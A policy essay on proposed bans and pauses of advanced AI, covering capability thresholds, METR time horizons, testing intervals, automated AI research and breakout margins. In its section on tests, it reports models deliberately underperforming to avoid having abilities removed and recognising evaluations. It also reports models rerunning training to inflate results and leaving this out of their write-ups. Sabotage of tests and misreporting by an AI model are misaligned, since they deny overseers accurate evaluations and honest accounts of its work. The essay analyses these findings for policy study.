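The ban would also be permanent and would at first apply only in the United States. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such agreements with the State Department's help, and the sponsors' summary mentions export controls. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that "we can do that again now".

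The comparison supports an agreement better than it supports stopping first, because Reagan didn't give up American missiles before the Soviet Union agreed to give up its own. A supporter of the bill can still argue that a country is unlikely to persuade others to ban something its own companies are openly trying to build. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

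### Lines that companies set for themselves

AI companies had capability thresholds before legislators did. A capability threshold is a stated ability that, once a model has it, triggers a duty to add safeguards or, less often, to stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two capability levels for biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. The company must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate at that level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" for similar dangers. When a model reaches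 one, the company must review a documented argument that the risk is acceptable before releasing it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* supplied a useful rule for doubtful cases. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons-related help, though it hadn't confirmed this. A company or a licensing official can act on that kind of doubt, but a criminal law can't easily work that way, since a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant's system had the forbidden ability.

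Companies can weaken the thresholds they set for themselves. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause. Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

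The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that people can't immediately shut down. A ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI restricts what a government does, so inspectors wouldn't need to know how capable the AI was. But a ban on systems able to copy themselves depends on what a system can do, and has the same measurement problems as the Sanders–Casar bill.

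### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known general measure, called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts that chance at 50%.

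METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks whose answers evaluators can check.

A legislator might like this measure because it gives one number and rises fairly steadily. But a 50% chance is a strange place to draw a line around danger, since an attacker may need only one success. METR's 2025 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give an idea of the difference. The model had an even chance on tasks of about an hour and an 80% chance on tasks of about 15 minutes. A simple curve that fits both figures is

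*p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* the time horizon. If the same curve held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, the model would complete a 243-hour task one time in ten, because 243 is nine times 27. Someone who ran it ten times on such tasks would have about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Nobody has shown that the curve still holds for tasks this long, but the example shows how far the ability that matters to an attacker may lie beyond the published horizon.

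Longer horizons are also expensive to measure. To time a 200-hour task, evaluators have to pay a skilled person for five working weeks, and they need several people and many tasks. At METR's rate, models' horizons would grow from 27 hours to 200 in a little over ten months, so evaluators would need to start now.

METR also found that on its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Comparing models with people can then still show that a model is ahead, but is less useful for judging by how much. Benchmarks with a maximum score have the same weakness. Work without a checkable answer, such as planning a research programme, is even harder to score, although METR reports that models are improving at such work too.

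Finally, these are largely software tasks, so they provide much evidence about hacking and automated programming but very little about whether a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

### How far could a model get between tests?

A model can cross a capability limit before anyone tests whether it has. Suppose a treaty forbids systems with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week, on hacking tasks. Officials test the leading models every six months, and the latest model scores just below the limit.

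If the horizon doubles every *d* months and officials test every *g* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*) between tests. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and tests every six months, that factor is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.17. If the best model had a horizon just under 40 hours at one test, a developer could have a model with a horizon of about 127 hours, or more than three working weeks, by the next. To keep models from passing 40 hours between tests, officials would have to act when a model reached 40/3.17, or about 12.6 hours.

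| Time between tests | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Alarm level for a 40-hour line | Growth if it doubles every 1.8 months | Alarm level for a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours | 1.5 times | 27 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 22 hours | 3.2 times | 12.6 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 12.6 hours | 10 times | 4 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4 hours | 102 times | 24 minutes |

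The faster rate is included because progress can speed up. Reason cites another METR assessment from November, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The 3.6-month doubling time may not halve, but if it did, a margin designed for the old rate could fail.

Officials would also have to allow for better scaffolds. If they think outsiders might double a model's horizon with methods the evaluators didn't use, they have to halve the alarm level again. With six-month tests and the slower rate, the alarm level would fall to about 6 hours.

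A 27-hour model would be well above that alarm but still below the legal line, which it would cross in about two months at METR's rate. Officials who chose the cautious alarm would have to restrict many systems that were still legal. Testing every month would let them set the alarm at 33 hours, before any allowance for scaffolds, so frequent tests are much better than a very wide margin.

The calculation assumes smooth growth, but one model can jump well ahead of the trend, and a developer may use a private model for months before an outsider sees it. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, addressed part of this problem by calling for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods), including in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. The company aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, larger than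 the fourfold interval, so that training could safely continue during the tests. Officials could require something similar if the developer let them see its training records.

### Tests that a model fails on purpose

All of this assumes that a model does its best when tested. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), researchers at Apollo Research gave models multiplication problems. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet read documentation saying that the developers would remove its arithmetic knowledge if it scored above 50%, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

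The experiment used an old model and planted the information where the model would find it, so it can't be used to estimate how often models underperform in ordinary tests. But the setup is uncomfortably similar to a legal threshold, because a law that bans every system above a published score gives the developer a reason to want a low score and might also give the model a reason to underperform.

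Models can also often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model could have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test may pass a test for deception and still deceive its users.

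Evaluators can train a model briefly on the task, which makes deliberate failure harder to keep up. They can also look for signs of underperformance in its written reasoning, or compare its test results with what it does in ordinary use. These methods need access to the weights, the reasoning or the company's records, which an inspector usually gets only if the law requires it.

### Approval case by case

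Under a ban, an official has to prove that an AI system crossed the line, whereas a developer that needs approval has to persuade the official that its system is acceptable. An unclear test result can then be a reason to refuse. Officials can also ask for new tests without waiting for legislators to rewrite a definition.

Two voluntary measures in Washington, one adopted and one proposed, would not stop a developer that disagreed with the evaluators. President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill described by Common Dreams, would have the government's standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents.

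Three stronger proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a later edition of the same newsletter, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This comes closest to a licence and especially suits open weights, because an official decides before anyone can download them. But a release rule does little about models that a company keeps for itself, like the main one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

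The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test models during training and with the company's own scaffolds. This would shorten the gap between tests and make hidden progress less likely. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. In the earlier example, officials could cap growth at, say, a doubling between tests and set the alarm at 20 hours, instead of guessing how quickly models would improve. They would still need a reliable way to measure that growth.

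Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also gives the government power to block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. This lets officials use their judgement about dangers nobody has listed, but it gives developers little idea of what would make a model acceptable and gives courts little basis for deciding whether an official acted fairly. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable two models was issued without any published threshold, which is a good reason to want written standards.

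Approval therefore still needs capability lines, though they can be less precise than those in a criminal law. A score above the line could lead to closer testing or to a presumption against release, which the developer could try to rebut. The Sanders–Casar list of precursors seems better suited to this than to deciding who goes to prison. An examiner can sensibly ask about hacking ability and help with weapons, even if nobody can define them precisely enough for a jury. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

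An approval office also takes time to build. Senator Hawley's S. 2938 would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to establish its testing programme, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Most measures in the SAFE AI draft would take 18 months to start. At METR's rate, time horizons would double five times in that time, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time human work.

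## Should development stop when AI starts to automate AI research?

Many supporters of a moratorium would stop development when AI begins to automate AI research, because they fear that developers would then pass every later limit before officials could react. An approval office that takes 18 months to set up may come too late if AI systems help to build their own successors.

AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research and development to AI, and "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only for full automation, in which AI builds better AI without human intervention. Politicians and company leaders often use the two terms loosely. A law that did the same could ban almost everything the leading companies do, or nothing they have done yet.

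### The feedback argument

A more capable model can do more research, and that research can produce a still more capable model. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new model without help from AI, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. It would build the second model in 6 months, the third in 3 and the fourth in 6 weeks. The total time would stay below 24 months however many models it built.

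If officials needed six months to write a rule for the second model, the company would have replaced that model more than three times before the rule took effect. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the evaluator METR, reports that some economic models predict automation could compress many years of progress into months.

Two small changes to the example show how heavily the result depends on the assumptions. In the first, AI can't speed up half of the original work. In the second, each model takes twice as much research as the one before because the easy improvements are gone.

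| Model | Months if research speed doubles each time | Months if AI can't speed up half the work | Months if each model also needs twice the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 6.75 | 12 |
| Total | 22.5 | 35.25 | 48 |

If each model multiplies research speed by *s* and the amount of research needed for the next model by *d*, each model takes *d*/*s* times as long to develop as the one before. Progress accelerates only if *s* is greater than *d*, and nobody has measured either well enough to forecast several generations ahead. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far automation could go. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces the assumptions behind their views.

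### What could slow the loop

Compute is probably the hardest obstacle to remove. An agent can write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but it needs chips to run them, and a large training run can take months no matter how quickly the agent writes the code. Better researchers can run fewer wasted experiments and try ideas on small models first. But that helps less if the University of Chicago team is right that the most important past improvements needed a lot of compute to develop.

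If researchers spend half their time programming and AI can't speed up the rest of their work, even instant programming would only double their research output. They may still produce far more than twice as much code, because they can test ideas that weren't worth the effort before. Kwa, of METR, has argued along these lines that a large increase in the amount of code a company produces doesn't mean its research has sped up as much, though some of his colleagues disagree.

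AI may also have poor research judgment. A model that chooses bad questions or misreads its results can waste a lot of compute, and people then have to check its work.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, at least at Anthropic. That is a reason to take the feedback argument seriously, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong the finding is.

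### Has research already sped up?

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They measured progress on an index that combines many benchmarks. Their main result, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

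Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

The main weakness is that the public can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The assessment also relied on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump and no lasting acceleration.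 An official without access to internal models could therefore notice the change many months late.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based this estimate on ratings from its own models, which might overstate Claude's role. The figure measures work rather than discoveries, so much of it could be routine tasks.

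According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), AISI cited this estimate in a letter to the British prime minister in November, along with a similar one from OpenAI. Each OpenAI researcher directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is six times as fast, because a person might have done some of the tasks much faster and skipped others.

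Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent something by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on AI chips, without internet access, to devise a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that technique.

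On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and the model seemed to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs many times, so their methods could look better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its private reasoning that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Newer models that apparently remembered the human paper still failed to match it, so having the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

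These findings are compatible because they measure different things: how fast a company's models improve, how much of its work AI leads, and whether a model can complete one inventive project alone. A company can go much faster if people choose the ideas and agents do most of the programming and testing. If Claude had led 26% of the work without taking any human time, and the rest had taken as long as before, the company would have been about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI help with the other 74% could account for much of the remaining gain.

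The evidence could understate or overstate how well AI can do research. Epoch AI tested a single invention with public models that are no longer the newest, and the company's agents may have much more compute. METR's result covers well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI has warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, which includes choosing a good research question.

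#### A line at twice the speed

A legislator might try to define the stopping point as a doubling of research speed. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

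If the law had set a limit of 2, a great deal would have depended on a gap of 0.03, even though METR's later confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The company would also have controlled most of the data. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it had few respondents. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

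Companies' own thresholds have given unclear or fairly mild warnings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in November, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for AI self-improvement. Under the company's framework, that rating requires safeguards but not a halt.

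If the line is any substantial help from AI with AI research, the leading companies have already crossed it. They haven't reached full automation because, according to AISI, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A moratorium would have to define a stopping point between the two.

### What counts as automating research?

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make training more efficient. The agent thinks of 40 changes, writes the code, tests them overnight and recommends the best three. The researcher reads a one-page summary and approves all three, and the company uses them to train its next model. It's unclear whether AI automated this research or a person did it with a good tool. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson treats the distinction between routine AI development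 and true recursive self-improvement as one regulators have to draw before they can decide which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

It helps to divide the work into four activities and ask what an inspector could see of each.

| Activity | What an inspector could check | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Records of which agent wrote each change | Whether the code advances AI or only fixes a tool |
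| Running experiments | Chip use and agents' logs | Which experiments could make models more capable |
| Choosing research directions | Agents' proposals and managers' decisions | Whether a person judged the idea or just approved it |
| Training a successor | A long run on thousands of chips | How much AI contributed to the design |

AI-written code would be a very bad place to draw the line. Programmers everywhere use the same agents for ordinary software, and a company could ask for a faster data-processing program without mentioning that it was for AI research. Banning all AI-written code at a few named companies would be clearer, but the ban would also cover their websites and security fixes.

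Experiments are easier to observe because they use the company's chips. SB 27, the California bill, relies on this by capping the share of compute that a very large developer can spend on frontier research. An inspector would have more trouble finding out what the experiments were for. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, so nobody could read more than a tiny sample of their records without using AI.

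Automating the choice of research directions matters most for the feedback argument, because people would no longer control where the research goes. It is also the easiest kind of automation to disguise. A company could have a manager sign every proposal, and in the example above, the researcher's signature would be genuine even if the agent had done all the thinking. Inspectors could interview staff and check how often people reject an agent's recommendations, but a low rejection rate might only mean that the recommendations are good.

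Training a successor model is by far the most visible step in automated AI research. Inspectors can monitor the chips, a large run has a fairly clear start, and an official can refuse permission before the new model exists. A rule on large training runs would miss small improvements that don't need one, such as better scaffolds and post-training that uses little compute, but it would interrupt the part of the self-improvement loop that depends on large new models.

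A criminal ban on "automating research" would work badly. Officials could instead consider evidence of automation when deciding whether to permit the next large training run. Before approving the run, they could require the developer to disclose which models it had used to prepare it and show that people had reviewed the important changes.

### Four proposals

#### Khanna's bill

In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna shared a summary of a planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The ban would also cover models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement.

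The agency would license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it directly. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

A ban on models that switch off their own controls is narrow and easy to defend. The ban on self-improvement may not cover the 40-change example, because a person started the work and approved the result. If the ban covered only full automation, a company could avoid it by keeping one person in the process. Training licences are therefore the stronger part of the plan, because the agency could refuse a run without proving that a model had improved itself.

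#### Casar's narrow ban

Representative Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the day after METR published its assessment. He then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against RSI could be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

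The act comes closest to a definition in its first forbidden trait, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. If Casar copied this wording, the agent in the example would be illegal before anyone used it, and so would most leading coding agents. Even a short bill could therefore be broad. His bill would better fit its name if it prohibited training a successor from research that people had not independently reviewed, and specified what a proper review involved.

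#### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted an option to slow down, but didn't request a halt, a threshold or a date.

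This makes the letter easy to sign, but its signatories also identify a real gap. They argue that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical means to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. A stopping point based on automated research would need those means, because each country would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

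#### Amodei's speed limit

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and government control over the pace of the frontier. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

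Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters, that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

The wait would give evaluators time with a model before it affected its successor, but the company's staff and older models could keep working on that successor. In the earlier example, in which each model doubles research speed, a three-month wait would lengthen the work on the second model from 6 months to 7.5, on the third from 3 to 4.5, and on the fourth from 1.5 to 3. The older models could then build the fifth in six weeks, before the wait on the fourth had ended. A fixed wait therefore slows the loop but can't stop it. Amodei's proposal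 to give the government the power to block risky training could.

The law would also have to define "much stronger". Otherwise a company could train a series of slightly stronger models and never trigger the wait.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to benefit themselves. The worry is fair for audits and embedded evaluators, whose costs a rich company can bear more easily than a new one. It is less convincing for the wait, which would mostly affect whichever companies had the strongest models, including Anthropic. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. A company that only wanted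 protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for either.

Other critics distrust the plan's source but don't think the plan is too strict. Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but questioning whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz supports much of the November plan but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Both concerns favour giving an independent agency the final decision, but neither counts against Amodei's reasons for waiting.

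### Would a stop also block safety research?

AI agents can search for security flaws, test models for deception and study how models work. Amodei argues that well-directed AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built or misused AI. A moratorium that forbade all automated AI research could deprive people of their most productive tools for solving these problems. This is a strong objection to the broadest bans, including one that copied the wording of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

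A general exemption for safety research would allow too much. A method that makes a model easier to understand may also help developers improve it, as Bensinger warned in 2023, and any company could describe a new training technique as safety work. Drafters would do better to restrict how the results are used than to rely on the research's stated purpose. AI agents could keep studying existing models, and companies could repair those models, but nobody could use the results in a large new training run without approval.

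Such a rule would allow much useful work. O'Brien's team used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each full training run of its filtered biology models. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow a run of that size if inspectors approved it, because the prohibition begins at about 40 times as much compute.

Stopping would still have a drawback, because a stronger model might find a safety method that today's models can't, though it is unclear whether it would do so reliably. In Epoch AI's test, the researchers detected the models' inflated results because they could check each training run against the claimed score. If an agent reports that it has made its successor honest, there may be no comparable score to check. Automation may therefore speed up capabilities work more than safety work, which is a reason to keep using existing models for safety research while holding back their successors.

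## When should a stop begin, and what should end it?

If governments hold back new models but let researchers keep using existing ones, the timing of the stop determines how strong those existing models are. An early stop would leave researchers with weaker tools, while a late one might leave them with some models that are already dangerous. Governments also need to decide what would let development resume, because a country considering whether to sign a ban will want to know how it could end.

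### Stopping now or at a trigger

Scher and colleagues want countries to stop as soon as they can agree to, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. An early stop is also easier to enforce, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to check what people run as well as what they train. A model that could do much of AI research might weaken limits on chips by finding ways to train AI with fewer of them. Waiting also gives companies time to spread more chips around the world, and governments time to build secret data centres.

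A conditional pause would instead let development continue until a model reaches a stated level of danger. A contributor to the September 2023 debate on pausing AI suggested basing the trigger on a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided. A developer might have to stop when its model could do 80% of the tasks this requires with 80% reliability, and could resume only after showing that it had dealt with the risk.

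A moratorium that begins only when a set trigger is reached would give safety researchers stronger models to study and give everyone practice in dealing with misuse. It should also be easier to enact, because no company would have to give up a product it already sells. Clearer evidence of danger might then persuade people to accept a longer halt than they would today. The main risk is that the trigger comes too late, but legislators could reduce that risk by setting it low.

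Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for danger with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, also thinks others will find it hard to believe a promise to stop later. Amodei made such a promise in November, when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but a rival company or government can't check what Anthropic believes.

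The 2023 argument about better tools has held up well. A halt that year would have left safety researchers with GPT-4, and they have since learned a lot from much stronger models. But people can make the same argument about every future model, so we can't use it to decide when to stop.

The 2023 proposal also assumed that progress would be slower by the time of the halt, which would have made a late stop less risky. METR's measurements show no slowdown, with time horizons now doubling about every 3.6 months. The prediction about political will was half right. Lawmakers have introduced several bills, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow down, but no government halted development after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies' own triggers have been unreliable too. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop. A trigger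 is therefore much more useful in a law with an outside evaluator and an automatic stop than in a company's policy.

### Would capability jump when the halt ended?

Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause in the 2023 debate, argued that a halt could make AI more dangerous afterwards. Companies couldn't train larger models, but engineers would keep improving chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. When the halt ended, developers could use this stored-up progress, called an overhang, all at once. A sudden jump is worse than a gradual rise because it leaves less time to find and fix one model's faults before a much stronger one replaces it.

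Suppose a halt on large training runs lasts five years. Belrose expected the computing power a given sum buys to double every two and a half years, so it would quadruple during the halt. If better methods also tripled training efficiency each year, as assumed in the draft treaty, they would contribute a further factor of 243. The first training run after the halt would then have 972 times (4 × 243) the effective computing power of an equally expensive run before it.

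The size of the jump depends heavily on what else the halt covers.

| What continues during the five years | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip development and research at full speed | 4 times | 243 times | 972 times |
| Chip development at full speed, research at half speed | 4 times | 16 times | 62 times |
| Chip development only | 4 times | None | 4 times |
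| Neither | None | None | None |

("Half speed" means that methods improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year.)

Without a halt, developers would also have gained a factor of 972 over the five years, growing about fourfold each year. In this example, the model that follows the halt is therefore no stronger than the one the world would have had by then anyway, but people meet the whole increase at once. If safety research stagnates without new models to test, as Belrose expected, one big jump is clearly worse than gradual growth, but it could be better if researchers solved some of the hard problems in the meantime.

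Belrose also assumed that a realistic halt would leave out hardware and apply only in some countries. The draft treaty would restrict research on both training methods and chip designs, so if it worked, the result would be near the bottom of the table. But factories could keep making chips under supervision, and companies might have many more chips at the end of the halt than at the start. The table doesn't count this, because it compares runs that cost the same. A halt by one country would be closer to the top row, since research would continue elsewhere.

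Officials could avoid a single jump by raising the limit gradually, as Finke (2026) envisages in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. This works well for a small backlog but could take a very long time for the largest one in the table. If officials let effective compute grow fourfold a year, about the rate before the halt, the backlog would never shrink, because chips and methods would be improving just as fast. They would have to allow faster growth or keep enforcing a limit indefinitely.

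Some opponents of a pause expect slow progress after it, rather than the sudden jump an overhang would cause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on enormous investment, and that a pause would frighten investors and leave developers to rely mostly on slow improvements in chips. If so, nobody could pay for the first big run that a sudden jump would require. Belrose's fear and wolajacy's can't both come true in full. A six-month halt might not drive investors away, but even at the fastest rates in the example, it would lead to only a twofold jump.

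### How close to danger can the line be?

A country might sign a ban and then secretly start building a prohibited system. The time it would need to finish is called its breakout time. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, so that other countries could notice an attempt and respond. An AI ban needs a similar margin. If inspectors need six months to discover a violation and governments need another six to stop it, the permitted systems have to be at least a year's work away from the dangerous ones.

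Suppose AI becomes intolerably dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours. This number is invented, since nobody knows where the danger begins. A violator that doubled its model's horizon every 3.6 months would multiply it by about ten in a year. To have a year's warning, governments would therefore have to forbid any model with a horizon above about 99 hours.

| Warning time wanted | Highest permitted horizon if the violator doubles it every 3.6 months | Highest permitted horizon if the violator takes twice as long |
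|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 315 hours | 561 hours |
| 1 year | 99 hours | 315 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 99 hours |
| 3 years | 1 hour | 31 hours |

Public models already reach 27 hours. At the faster rate, two years' warning would mean withdrawing the best of them. Some supporters of a pause want three years, which would mean returning to roughly the models of March 2025. Withdrawal would achieve little if people had already downloaded the weights of similar models.

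Slowing the violator is a much better option. If a violator took twice as long to make the same progress, governments could have three years' warning without withdrawing any 27-hour model. The most obvious way is to limit its chips. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving existing chips in use could make breakout quick. They estimate that if countries got rid of the chips and the means of making them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspectors to notice violations early. They also mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would each install switches that let the other permanently shut off its chip clusters.

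The table assumes a steady rate of progress. If a violator's models could speed up its research, its progress would accelerate as it neared the dangerous level, and governments would have less warning than the table shows. This is a strong reason to stop before models can do much AI research. The leading companies have probably passed that point, so a ban that began now would need tighter control of chips to give the same warning.

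### What a company or country gains by stopping alone

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped alone for a year would therefore probably lose its lead without delaying anyone else by much. If its rivals agreed to stop too, the halt could last until developers outside the agreement caught up or a participant cheated.

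A commenter under StanislavKrym's post argues against stopping alone. If a company puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% when it builds powerful AI first, but only 60% when a rival does, it should expect dropping out to make things worse. The reasoning is valid, but every company can use it, because each is likely to trust itself most. It also gives them a reason to want an agreement, since the chance of a good outcome might rise above 80% if they all went more slowly.

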